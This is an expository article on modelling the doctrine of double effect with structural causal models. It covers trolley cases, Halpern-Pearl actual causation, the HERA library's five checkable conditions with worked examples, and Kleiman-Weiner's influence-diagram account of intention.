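# Modelling double effect and moral permissibility with structural causal models

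## The doctrine of double effect, the trolley cases and structural causal models

The doctrine of double effect, a principle in moral philosophy, holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Whether a harm is a means or a side effect depends largely on how the action causes the good result. Several researchers in computer science and psychology have therefore tried to express the doctrine, or the everyday judgments it describes, as calculations on causal models.

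### The conditions of the doctrine

Historians usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Aquinas argued that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. He concluded that a man who kills his attacker while meaning to save his own life acts lawfully as long as he uses no more force than he needs.

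Later Catholic writers turned this into a list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two versions, one from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* and one that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. They come to much the same thing:

1. The act is good, or at least neutral, in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
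4. The good effect is weighty enough to justify accepting the bad one.

The textbook example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The other bombs civilians so that their deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. Even if both kill the same number of people with the same certainty, the doctrine permits the first raid, if the target matters enough, and forbids the second.

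Conditions 2 and 3 are usually either both met or both violated, but condition 2 concerns what the agent intends, while condition 3 concerns how the act leads to the result. A pilot who bombs a factory partly because he wants the families next door dead violates condition 2, even though their deaths do nothing to destroy the factory. If a pilot aims only at the factory, but the unintended civilian deaths end the war, the case violates condition 3 because the good result came about through the harm. A program that checks the doctrine must therefore be given different information for each condition.

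*Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) defends the view that to intend something is to choose it as one's end or as a means to that end. Any other effect is a side effect, however certain it is. In Moschella's example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades intends to absorb the blast but does not intend to die. This narrow definition raises the problem of closeness, which is the difficulty of explaining why someone who intends to hit a person with a trolley does not thereby intend that person's death.

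Condition 4 requires more than summaries of the doctrine sometimes suggest. A harm is not excused merely because nobody intended it; a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, whatever he intends. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for a less harmful way of reaching the same end. Moschella objects to treating this condition as arithmetic, though weighing five strangers against one makes it look like a head count. She argues that numbers alone no longer settle the matter if the one is your eight-year-old daughter or the five are escaped murderers. Her objection is a fair warning about the formal models, since they need a number or a ranking to apply this condition, and lives saved are the obvious thing to count.

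In traditional Catholic applications of the doctrine, killing an innocent person as a means is always forbidden. A secular version can be weaker, requiring a larger benefit to justify a harm as a means than to justify the same harm as a side effect. It does not specify how much larger the benefit must be.

### Three trolley cases

Philippa Foot invented the original trolley story, in which the driver of a runaway trolley must choose between two tracks. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gives the choice to a bystander and adds variants. Three of the resulting cases are relevant here.

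In the **switch case**, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can pull a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one person.

In the **loop case**, the side track loops back to the main track, so a diverted trolley would still kill the five if nothing stopped it. The one person on the side track is heavy enough to stop it. Diverting the trolley saves the five only because it hits him.

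In the **footbridge case**, the bystander stands on a bridge over the line beside a very heavy man, and there is no side track. Pushing the man into the trolley's path will kill him but stop the trolley, saving the five.

In each case, one person dies and five live if the bystander acts. To distinguish the cases, Thomson considered a test of whether an agent uses someone, which asks if the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent started. In the switch case he could, by turning the trolley onto the empty side track. In the footbridge case he could not. In the loop case he could not either, because the trolley would go round the empty loop and hit the five.

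The doctrine usually permits pulling the lever in the switch case. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives the standard reason, which is that the death is merely a side effect of the rescue. The doctrine forbids pushing the man off the footbridge because the rescue works by having the trolley hit him. The same reasoning forbids turning the trolley in the loop case, but Thomson thought that the bystander may turn it there too. She admitted that some people feel more uneasy about the loop case, but she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

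If she is right, the difference between means and side effects cannot explain why some cases are permissible and others are not. Thomson appealed instead to rights, arguing that a bystander may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, provided that the steps he takes do not themselves infringe the rights of the fewer. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights, but throwing a switch infringes nobody's. Many philosophers have since treated the loop case as a refutation of the doctrine. Frances Kamm responded to cases of this kind with a "doctrine of triple effect", which, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord summarise it, allows such actions as long as the agent does not explicitly intend the harm.

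Philosophers also disagree about the switch case. Thomson argued in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who held an absolutist version of the doctrine, denied that it permits him to do so. A model that reproduces the usual verdicts therefore represents one common reading of the doctrine. Matching people's judgments of the cases is a further task, and people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop case than in the switch case.

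### The switch case in two equations

Thomson's vanishing test changes one fact, leaves the rest of the situation alone and asks what follows. Structural causal models give that kind of question a precise form. Such a model is a set of variables with an equation for each one that says how its value is fixed by the others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe the switch case with three variables:

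- A is 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 if he does not.
- O1 is 1 if the five people die and 0 if they live.
- O2 is 1 if the one person dies and 0 if he lives.

Two equations connect them:

- O1 = 1 − A (the five die if the bystander does nothing)
- O2 = A (the one dies if the bystander pulls the lever)

Something outside the model, such as the bystander's decision, determines the value of A. Modellers call such outside factors *exogenous* variables and a particular setting of them a *context*. Variables whose values the model's equations determine are *endogenous*. Given a context, one can work out every value by solving the equations in order, as long as no variable depends on itself through other variables.

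Unlike in algebra, the equals sign here means that the right-hand side determines the left, and not the other way round. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare it to an assignment in a programming language. O2 = A means that the lever determines whether the one person dies, and saving him by other means would not push the lever back.

The causal graph has an arrow from X to Y wherever Y depends on X, a convention still used in work such as *Unintended Consequences* (2026). In the switch case, arrows run from A to O1 and from A to O2, but none connects O1 and O2. The graph contains less information than the equations. If the first equation were O1 = A, so that pulling the lever killed everybody, the arrows would be the same.

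An intervention sets a variable to a value by force, overriding its equation, to see what else changes. Suppose the bystander has pulled the lever, so A = 1, O1 = 0 and O2 = 1. To find out what would have happened otherwise:

1. Strike out whatever fixed the value of A and write A = 0 in its place.
2. Leave the other two equations as they are.
3. Solve them again: O1 = 1 − 0 = 1, and O2 = 0.

If he had left the lever alone, the five would have died and the one would have lived. This intervention is usually written [A ← 0].

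We learn more by intervening on the death of the one. We keep the lever pulled (A = 1) and replace O2 = A with O2 = 0, as if he had jumped clear at the last moment. O1 is still 1 − 1 = 0, so the five live, and his death contributed nothing to their survival. This is more or less Thomson's test written in symbols.

The loop case needs a different first equation. If O2 = 1 means that the trolley hits and kills the one person, the simplest version is O1 = 1 − O2 and O2 = A, since the five live only if the trolley hits him. This model gives the same outcomes as the switch model whether or not the lever is pulled, so moving the lever can't distinguish them. But if O2 is forced to 0 with the lever pulled, O1 becomes 1 in the loop model and the five die. The graph is now a chain from A to O2 to O1, with the harm in the middle. In this setting, a means is an event through which the agent's action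 brings about its goal, so the person's death is a means.

### But-for causes and actual causes

These comparisons rely on the but-for test of causation, which lawyers also use. A but-for cause is an event without which the effect would not have happened. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) states this in terms of interventions: X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both actually occur and setting X to some other value x′ would prevent the outcome. Pulling the lever is a but-for cause of the one person's death in both models above, but that death is a but-for cause of the five people's survival only in the loop model.

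The test breaks down when a backup stands ready. In the standard example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy is waiting with a rock of his own and would have thrown it if she had not. Write ST for "Suzy throws", BT for "Billy throws" and BS for "the bottle shatters". The equations are:

- BT = 1 − ST (Billy throws exactly when Suzy does not)
- BS = 1 if ST = 1 or BT = 1, and 0 otherwise

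Suzy throws, so ST = 1, BT = 0 and BS = 1. To apply the but-for test, we set ST to 0. Billy's equation then gives BT = 1, so the bottle still shatters. The test therefore implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break, which is absurd, since hers is the only rock anyone threw.

The remedy is to hold Billy's behaviour fixed at its actual value. He did not throw, so BT stays at 0, and when ST is then set to 0, the bottle survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that Suzy's throw affects the bottle along two paths, directly and through Billy, and that the two effects cancel out. Fixing BT removes the path through Billy and reveals the direct effect of Suzy's throw.

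The Halpern-Pearl definition of *actual cause* generalises this move. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome when three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually happen.
- **AC2.** One can hold some set of other variables at their actual values so that changing X then prevents the outcome. The set may be empty.
- **AC3.** X contains nothing superfluous. Without this clause, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as the cause of a fire.

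When the set in AC2 is empty, the condition reduces to the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. The wider definition adds only the causes that the but-for test misses because a backup would have produced the same outcome.

The restriction to actual values came with Halpern's 2015 revision. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions also allowed variables to be held at values they did not have, under further restrictions, and so counted some odd things as causes. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The man survives. The earlier definitions make the antidote a cause of his survival, because it would have made a difference had there been poison. The 2015 revision does not count it as a cause by itself, because there was no poison, and holding other variables at their actual values never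 makes his survival depend on the antidote.

In a harder version of the rock story, both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy are symmetrical in it, so no definition could identify only Suzy's throw as the cause. The solution is to add variables for whose rock hits, with an equation under which Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, but if we remove Billy's throw instead, it shatters whatever we hold fixed.

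So the answer depends on which variables the modeller included. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models of the same story can give different results about what caused what. They regard this as a merit because it shifts the argument to which model describes the situation better. Halpern adds that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual cause is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that it is useful.

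For double effect, whether a harm counts as a means can depend on which causal test is used. Consider a version of the loop case with a barrier that rises only if the trolley gets past the one person. His body stops the trolley, so the barrier stays down. If the trolley had missed him, the barrier would have saved the five, so his death is not a but-for cause of their survival. By the but-for test, then, the bystander did not use him as a means. But if the barrier is held down, as it actually was, the five survive only if he is hit, so by this second test the bystander did use him.

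### What a causal graph lacks

A causal graph shows what depends on what, but applying the doctrine of double effect also requires values and intentions. In the switch graph, one arrow from A leads to the fate of the five and the other to the death of the one, but the graph doesn't mark the first as the goal and the second as the side effect. If a bystander pulled the lever because he hated the man on the side track and cared nothing for the five, the same equations would hold, but the rescue would be the side effect. The graph also doesn't represent death as bad, or five deaths as worse than one.

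In some models, a person specifies the agent's intentions by hand. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes one for a smart home that can control the lights during a fire. The model lists what the agent intends and how good or bad each consequence is separately from the causal mechanisms. It builds on work in HERA, a software library. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) explains that HERA's user supplies a causal model of the situation, and the program then checks ethical principles against it as logical formulas. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, raises the concern that a human must build these models in advance, so the agent cannot revise its causal graph when circumstances change.

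A modeller who specifies intentions by hand could also let a moral judgment of the act determine which intentions to enter, and the model's verdict would then only reproduce that judgment. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on double effect gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many people would say that this agent intended the workman's death but that the bystander in the switch case did not, though the two cases have the same causal structure.

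Other models compute intentions from the agent's utilities, numbers that represent how much he values each outcome. Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did this with influence diagrams, causal graphs with nodes for decisions, states of the world and utilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner used structural causal models, adding probabilities for cases where the agent is unsure what his action will do. Roughly, they define an agent as intending an outcome if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. A well-meaning bystander in the switch case would not pull the lever if doing so did not save the five, so he intends their survival. He would still pull it if it did not harm the one, so he does not intend that death. The same calculation on the same graph gives the opposite answer when the bystander's utilities are replaced with the hater's.

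## Causal agency models: double effect as five conditions a program can check

The most direct way to add values and intentions to a causal graph is to write them in by hand. Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark proposed this for robots in 2016. A year later, he, Felix Lindner and Bernhard Nebel used the same idea to build the HERA library (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), which includes the doctrine of double effect among its principles.

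### Rescue robots and the logic of agency

Bentzen's example came from an experiment by the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues. One robot had to keep others, which stood in for people, out of a dangerous area by moving in front of them. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* course, this caused the other robots slight discomfort but also made them turn away. If two of them were equally far off, the rescuer could dither and save neither. Robohub, a robotics website, describes one run in which the rescuer saved one robot, turned briefly towards the other and gave up. In another run, it dithered so much that it lost both.

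Bentzen wanted robots to follow principles that do more than add up consequences. To state such principles precisely, *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (Bentzen, 2016) combines two kinds of formal model. STIT ("seeing to it that"), a logic of agency, describes a moment at which several agents each choose among the actions open to them. Judea Pearl's causal graphs describe what follows from those choices. Bentzen put the agents' actions at the roots of the graph, so that once every agent has chosen, the graph's equations determine everything else. He represented an agent's intentions as a set of consequences. Any consequence outside the set is unintended, and an agent whose action has no influence on a result is a bystander to it.

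Bentzen applied this method to Winfield's dilemma in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016). The doctrine permits an action exactly when a certain logical formula is true in the model. The discomfort is a side effect if it and the turning away are separate effects of the robot's movement, but a means if the people turn away because they are uncomfortable. The modeller has to decide which of these happens before using any formula to settle the moral question.

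Bentzen recommended double effect only for disasters that threaten many lives and for military use. For most civilian settings, including self-driving vehicles and many rescue robots, he preferred a rule that the robot's action must leave most of the people involved better off and no one worse off. He reserved plain utilitarianism for very remote cases. He conceded that precise criteria for telling these contexts apart are hard to find.

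### The parts of a causal agency model

Bentzen's 2016 proposal was a piece of logic without a program to run it, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord pointed out. HERA supplied the program. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, define a causal agency model as a list of six things, (A, C, F, I, u, W):

- A is the set of actions, with one true/false variable for each thing the agent can do. Refraining counts as an action and has its own variable.
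- C is the set of consequences, which are also true/false variables.
- F is the set of equations, one for each consequence.
- I is a list of intention sets, one for each action.
- u gives the utility of each action and consequence as a whole number. Negative numbers mark bad things and positive numbers good ones.
- W is the set of options. Each option makes exactly one action true and the others false.

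In the equations, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". So c3 := a0 ∧ ¬c1 means that c3 happens if the agent does a0 and c1 does not happen. Lindner and colleagues forbid circular dependence.

The modeller writes the intention sets by hand, subject to three rules. A set may not contain both an event and its negation. It must contain the action itself, since the agent means to do what it does. The action must also causally influence every consequence in the set, so the set for pulling a lever cannot include the rain stopping.

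HERA uses the but-for test for causation, so y ⇝ z means that y is a but-for cause of z in the chosen option. Lindner and colleagues call everything that an action causes by this test a "direct consequence", even if it comes several steps later. They know Halpern's wider definitions of actual cause but set them aside as irrelevant to their purposes, and this choice produces an odd result in the boat case below.

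In the switch case, the good result is that five people do not die, which the model expresses as the negation of a consequence. The formal definition of a direct consequence mentions only variables, but the worked examples also assign utilities to negations and count them as results. Without this, the switch case would have no good result.

### The five conditions

Let a be the action, and let c and d stand for any of its direct consequences, negations included. HERA permits a under the doctrine of double effect if all of the following hold:

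1. u(a) ≥ 0. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. If the agent intends c, then u(c) ≥ 0. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. For at least one c, the agent intends c and u(c) > 0. The agent intends something good.
4. There is no pair c and d with u(c) < 0, u(d) > 0 and c ⇝ d. Nothing bad causes anything good.
5. The utilities of all the direct consequences add up to more than 0. The good outweighs the bad.

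The traditional lists have four conditions because they state the requirement about intention once, whereas HERA splits it into conditions 2 and 3.

Condition 4 is stricter than a ban on using harm as a means to one's goal, because it applies to every good consequence, even those the agent wasn't aiming at. Like the older Catholic wording, it forbids the factory raid in which unintended civilian deaths happen to end the war. Unlike the weaker secular version of the doctrine, it is also absolute. It rules out an action even if a bad consequence worth −1 causes a good one worth 1,000,000.

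Condition 5, by contrast, is lenient. HERA requires only a total score above zero, whereas Catholic writers require a "proportionately grave reason". An action that kills four people as a side effect of saving five scores −4 + 5 = 1 and passes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version at least lets the modeller set a threshold that the net benefit must exceed.

### The switch case

Here is the switch case in HERA's notation, with the numbers that Lindner and colleagues use:

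- The actions are a1 (throw the switch) and a2 (refrain).
- The consequences are c1 (the one person dies) and c2 (the five die).
- The equations are c1 := a1 and c2 := ¬a1.
- The utilities are u(c1) = −1, u(c2) = −5, u(¬c1) = 1 and u(¬c2) = 5.
- The intention set for throwing the switch is {a1, ¬c2}. The bystander intends to throw it and intends that the five not die.

Suppose the bystander throws the switch. The equations make c1 true and c2 false, so the one dies and the five live. If we force a1 to be false, both values change. The direct consequences of a1 are therefore c1 and ¬c2, and the results for the conditions are as follows.

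1. Nobody has given the act of throwing a switch a value of its own, so u(a1) = 0. It passes.
2. The only consequence the bystander intends is ¬c2, with utility 5. It passes.
3. That same consequence is good, since 5 > 0. It passes.
4. The one bad consequence is c1, and the one good consequence is ¬c2. As in the earlier two-equation model, forcing c1 to be false while the switch stays thrown leaves the five alive. It passes.
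5. The total is −1 + 5 = 4. It passes.

HERA therefore permits throwing the switch, which is the usual verdict. Testing condition 4 requires the intervention that distinguishes the switch case from the loop case, while the other four conditions can be checked from the numbers and the intention set alone.

### The lying robot

An elderly-care robot has the job of getting Mr. Smith to exercise and eat healthily. He is unmotivated, so the robot lies to him, saying that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. Mr. Smith then starts doing his daily exercises.

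The action a1 is telling the lie, and its consequences form a chain:

- c1 := a1 (Mr. Smith has a false belief)
- c2 := c1 (he feels motivated)
- c3 := c2 (he exercises)
- c4 := c3 (he is healthy)

The false belief has utility −1, being healthy 5 and being unhealthy −5. The robot intends only his health, so its intention set is {a1, c4}.

The lie satisfies four of the five conditions. In this version of the model, lying has no value of its own, the robot intends something good and nothing bad, and the total value is −1 + 5 = 4. But if we force c1 to be false, Mr. Smith is not motivated, does not exercise and does not become healthy. A bad consequence therefore causes a good one (c1 ⇝ c4), so the lie is impermissible under condition 4.

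The total of 4 is the same as in the switch case. By arithmetic alone, deceiving Mr. Smith for his health is as good as killing one person to save five. HERA permits one and forbids the other only because of where the harm is in the graph.

Lindner and colleagues describe a second way to model the lie. Someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself, and not just because false beliefs are bad, can give −1 to the action a1. Condition 1 then forbids the lie before the program checks any consequences. Both models give the same verdict, but the modeller supplies it directly in the second, whereas in the first the program derives it from the causal graph and the modeller's judgement that false beliefs are bad.

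Moschella counts a chosen means as intended, so she would include the false belief, c1, in the robot's intention set, and the lie would then also violate condition 2. HERA's rules do not require the set to include the means. In the worked examples, the sets contain the act and the end, so condition 4 alone has to rule out harmful means.

### The sinking boat

A boat carrying four people is about to sink because it is overloaded. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he will die and the other three will live. If they do not, all four will drown. The model has three consequences:

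- c1 := ¬a1 (the boat sinks unless the crew throw him overboard)
- c2 := a1 ∨ c1 (the big man dies if they throw him overboard or the boat sinks)
- c3 := c1 (the other three die if the boat sinks)

His death has utility −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the three have utility −3 and their survival +3. The crew intend to save the three, so the intention set is {a1, ¬c3}.

HERA permits throwing the man overboard, although the case resembles the footbridge case and one would expect a program for double effect to forbid it. Lindner and colleagues explain that the action is not a but-for cause of his death. If a1 is forced to be false, the boat sinks and he dies anyway, so his death is not among the action's direct consequences. The remaining direct consequences are that the boat stays afloat, which has no utility of its own, and that three people live. The total utility is 3, with no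 bad consequence counted.

This explanation is uncomfortable because the crew throw a man into the sea and, by HERA's test, do not cause him to drown. Halpern and Pearl widened the but-for test to handle this kind of case. If we hold fixed the fact that the boat stayed afloat and remove the throw, he lives, so by the wider definition the crew did cause his death.

The program would permit the throw even if we counted his death among the consequences. The total would fall to −1 + 3 = 2, which is still above zero. To check condition 4, we force c2 to be false, as if he could survive in the water, and ask whether the other three still live. They do, because c3 depends only on whether the boat sinks. His death is therefore not a means of saving them, so condition 4 holds.

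The act is permitted because the model has no arrow from c2 to c3. The crew need the man out of the boat but do not need him dead, and his death is the only fact about him that the model represents. The problem of closeness therefore reappears as a question about which variables to include. By the same reasoning, a person who pushes a man off a footbridge needs a heavy body on the track but does not need the man to die.

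### The verdicts side by side

Lindner and colleagues applied two other principles to the same models. The utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. The Pareto principle permits an option unless some alternative dominates it. An alternative dominates an option if it has all the option's good consequences and no additional bad ones, and is better in at least one respect. They included both principles partly because a psychological study by Kuhnert and others had found that people rate a dilemma as difficult when the two disagree.

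| Case | Option | Double effect | Utilitarian | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Throw the switch | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Switch | Refrain | Not applicable | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Boat | Throw the man overboard | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Boat | Refrain | Not applicable | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lying robot | Lie | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Lying robot | Refrain | Not applicable | Forbidden | Permitted |

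In the boat case, the Pareto principle forbids refraining because the big man dies either way, so throwing him overboard makes no one worse off. The lie is the only action in the table that double effect forbids.

The "not applicable" entries do not fit the rest of the paper. Lindner and colleagues do say that double effect cannot evaluate refraining, because refraining as they model it has no direct consequences. But a page later they write that double effect permits both throwing the switch and leaving it alone, and that the robot may refrain from lying because refraining brings nothing about.

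The definition supports neither answer. Refraining (a2) appears in none of the equations, so it causes nothing, and an agent can intend only what its action influences. Someone who refrains therefore cannot intend any good consequence, which violates condition 3. Condition 5 fails too, because it requires the utilities of the consequences to sum to more than 0, and with no consequences the sum is 0. A program that applied the five conditions literally would forbid refraining in all three cases, so the robot would be permitted neither to lie to Mr. Smith nor to refrain. "Not applicable" is the most sensible of the three answers, since the doctrine is about acts that have both good and bad effects.

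The way Lindner and colleagues model refraining also commits them to one side of the old dispute over doing and allowing harm. They explain in a footnote that refraining, in their models, never directly causes harm, though it may let harm happen. Yet the switch model contains c2 := ¬a1, so *not throwing the switch* is a but-for cause of the five deaths, while *refraining* causes nothing, even though both describe the same inaction. The difference between doing and allowing harm comes from giving inaction its own variable and leaving that variable unconnected to any other.

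### What the program checks and what the modeller supplies

The design is valuable because users can trace every verdict to a condition. HERA's output lists which conditions the action meets and which it violates, and the group's prototype robot, IMMANUEL, turns this into speech. When asked about lying, the robot can reply that double effect does not allow it because lying would use a bad means. Anyone who disagrees can then point to the equation or number they reject, which they could not do if the output were only "forbidden".

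Traceability helps after a strange verdict but does not prevent one. The smart home in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* ran on Juno, a later reimplementation of HERA. The home's designers wanted it to switch on the lights during a fire at night so that people could see their way out. They gave "lights on" a utility of −1, for the electricity, and "people are safe" a utility of 10. Because people needed the lights to escape, a bad consequence was causing a good one. Condition 4 bans this absolutely, so the system would not evacuate the house, even though the benefit was much larger than the harm.

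The designers blamed condition 4, but their simplified model also violates condition 2, because it lists "lights on" as an intended consequence of turning on the lights. They could not at first agree on a repair, but now lean towards making the use of electricity a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that the −1 is no longer on the causal path to safety. They argue that having the people affected approve a model isn't enough, because each line can look reasonable to someone who does not work out what the lines imply together. I find it hard to see how anyone could have guessed those implications from reading "lights on = −1".

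A deeper problem is that HERA checks the intentions it is given but cannot infer them. If the bystander hates the man on the side track, the intention set in the switch model is {a1, c1} instead of {a1, ¬c2}, and conditions 2 and 3 both fail. HERA accepts either set as input, since the action influences both outcomes, and cannot tell which one describes the bystander. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's theorem prover does derive the agent's intention to save the people on the track from the agent's belief that it ought to save them, but the modeller still has to write in that obligation.

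A program should arguably keep intentions separate from utilities, because it would get intentions wrong if it inferred them directly from utilities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that most people would put a high value on winning a million dollars but do not intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach.

Writing intentions by hand is also hard work. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, found that users struggled to specify the goals of each action because they had to foresee the causal network that the equations would produce. Juno therefore uses a single list of goals for the whole system, which is less work, though someone still has to write it. A consequence counts as a goal of an action if it is on the list and the action causes it. If "the five do not die" is on the list, throwing the switch gets the same goal that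 Lindner and colleagues wrote in by hand.

HERA also does not check whether the agent could have reached the same end with less harm, as plausible versions of the doctrine require. If the bystander also had a brake that would stop the trolley without hurting anyone, throwing the switch would still kill one, save five and score 4, so it would pass all five conditions.

### Extensions of HERA and its use since 2017

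Lindner and colleagues named two limitations of their approach. The first is that people have to engineer the models, and they hoped to ease this burden by letting a robot assign probabilities to several models. The second is that the models do not represent the people an action affects. Bentzen and Lindner addressed the second limitation in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) by adding a principle that forbids treating anyone merely as a means.

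An example in the Edinburgh course shows how the Kantian principle differs from double effect. Bob gives Alice flowers only so that Celia will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is. The Kantian principle forbids the gift because Bob's plan works through Alice and none of his goals benefits her. Double effect permits it because nothing bad happens to anyone.

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended the approach from single actions to sequences of actions. Its version permits pulling the lever in the switch case but forbids the push in the footbridge case. The man's death is a means to saving the five, because if it is removed from the effects of the push, the trolley kills them. The push is also bad in itself, but only because the modellers gave it a utility of −1. The paper also narrowed the means condition so that a harm counts as a means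 only if it serves one of the agent's goals. The pilot whose unintended killing ends the war would therefore no longer violate that condition.

Plans make the means condition much harder to check. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that somebody can see an object. If the program deletes the light from only one action, the object is still visible, so it must delete the light from both to show that the light was needed. In other plans, such as one that presses a toggle switch twice, deleting one occurrence of an effect reveals its role, but deleting every occurrence hides it. The program may therefore have to try every combination of deletions, and the number of combinations doubles with each further occurrence. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel proved that checking a plan for double effect is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

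HERA remains available in Python and Prolog versions, and the University of Edinburgh has used it for hands-on teaching. No extension of the library seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Recent work in the field cites the approach mainly for limitations it tries to overcome. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) places Lindner's work on plans among the approaches that assume determinism, meaning that each action has one certain outcome. Its example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he does, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. HERA's equations would have to specify one of these outcomes before the program could check whether Carla's death was a side effect.

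## Kleiman-Weiner's influence diagrams and what an agent intended

HERA can check a bystander's intentions only after someone has entered them. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to calculate intentions instead. They start with what the agent values and how the situation works, find the agent's best plan, and then determine which of its results the plan depends on. Kleiman-Weiner (2018) developed the model further in his doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*.

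### Bratman's intentions

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues took their idea of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treats intentions as parts of partial plans, which organise what a person does over time. An intention differs from a desire because it commits the person. In an example Kleiman-Weiner borrows from him, someone can want a milkshake and also want to diet without being irrational, but cannot intend to do both.

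Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues drew five requirements from Bratman. Intentions should:

1. be partial plans in which the means fit the ends;
2. predict the expected effects of actions;
3. separate the outcomes an agent is committed to from mere side effects;
4. look ahead to future actions;
5. give reasons for acting, which people can then use in further reasoning, such as judging whether the act was permissible.

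Double effect depends on the third requirement. Cohen and Levesque (1990) had earlier tried to meet it in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, using a logic of beliefs and goals in which an agent need not intend every side effect it foresees. That logic did not represent probabilities or utilities.

### Diagrams, policies and foreseen outcomes

An influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Circles stand for states of the world, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for utilities. Equations determine the states and utilities from the nodes that point to them, sometimes with an element of chance. The agent chooses the values of the decision nodes.

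In the switch case, the only decision is whether to throw the switch. This decision determines which track the trolley takes, and therefore whom it hits and who dies. Two utility nodes at the bottom of the diagram represent how much the bystander values the fate of the five and the fate of the one.

A *policy*, written σ, is a choice for every decision node. An *outcome*, written ζ, gives a value to every node in the diagram, and its total utility U(ζ) is the sum of its utility nodes. The expected utility of a policy is the average of these totals, weighted by how likely each outcome is under that policy:

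EU(σ) = Σ P(ζ | σ) × U(ζ), summed over all outcomes ζ

The best policy, σ*, is the one with the highest expected utility. In the calculations below, each survivor adds 1 point and each thrown switch subtracts 0.05, the values Kleiman-Weiner uses in the thesis. Throwing the switch then scores 5 − 0.05 = 4.95 and leaving it alone scores 1, so the best policy is to throw it.

The next step picks out one result of that policy, the *best foreseen outcome*:

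F = the outcome ζ with the largest U(ζ) × P(ζ | σ*)

F is what will happen if chance plays no part, and otherwise an optimistic forecast that leaves out backup plans. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues justify this by pointing to efficient planning programs, which plan for likely events and replan if something goes wrong.

The formula goes wrong when utilities are negative. Suppose a policy leads to an outcome worth −1 with probability 0.9 and to one worth −5 with probability 0.1. The products are −0.9 and −0.5. The second is larger, so F is the worse and less likely outcome. Counting survivors instead of deaths avoids this problem in the trolley cases.

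Optimism also has odd results for long shots. If a lottery ticket is a good enough bet to buy, F can be the outcome in which it wins, and the buyer then counts as intending to win. Kleiman-Weiner concedes that "hopes" would be the better word. But criminal law treats some long shots as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits his target, he counts as having intended to, because otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity.

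### Intention as what the plan depends on

Given σ* and F, an intention is a set of nodes, with their values, that meets three conditions:

1. Every node in the set has the value it takes in F.
2. Removing the set from the diagram changes the best policy.
3. No smaller part of the set would do the same.

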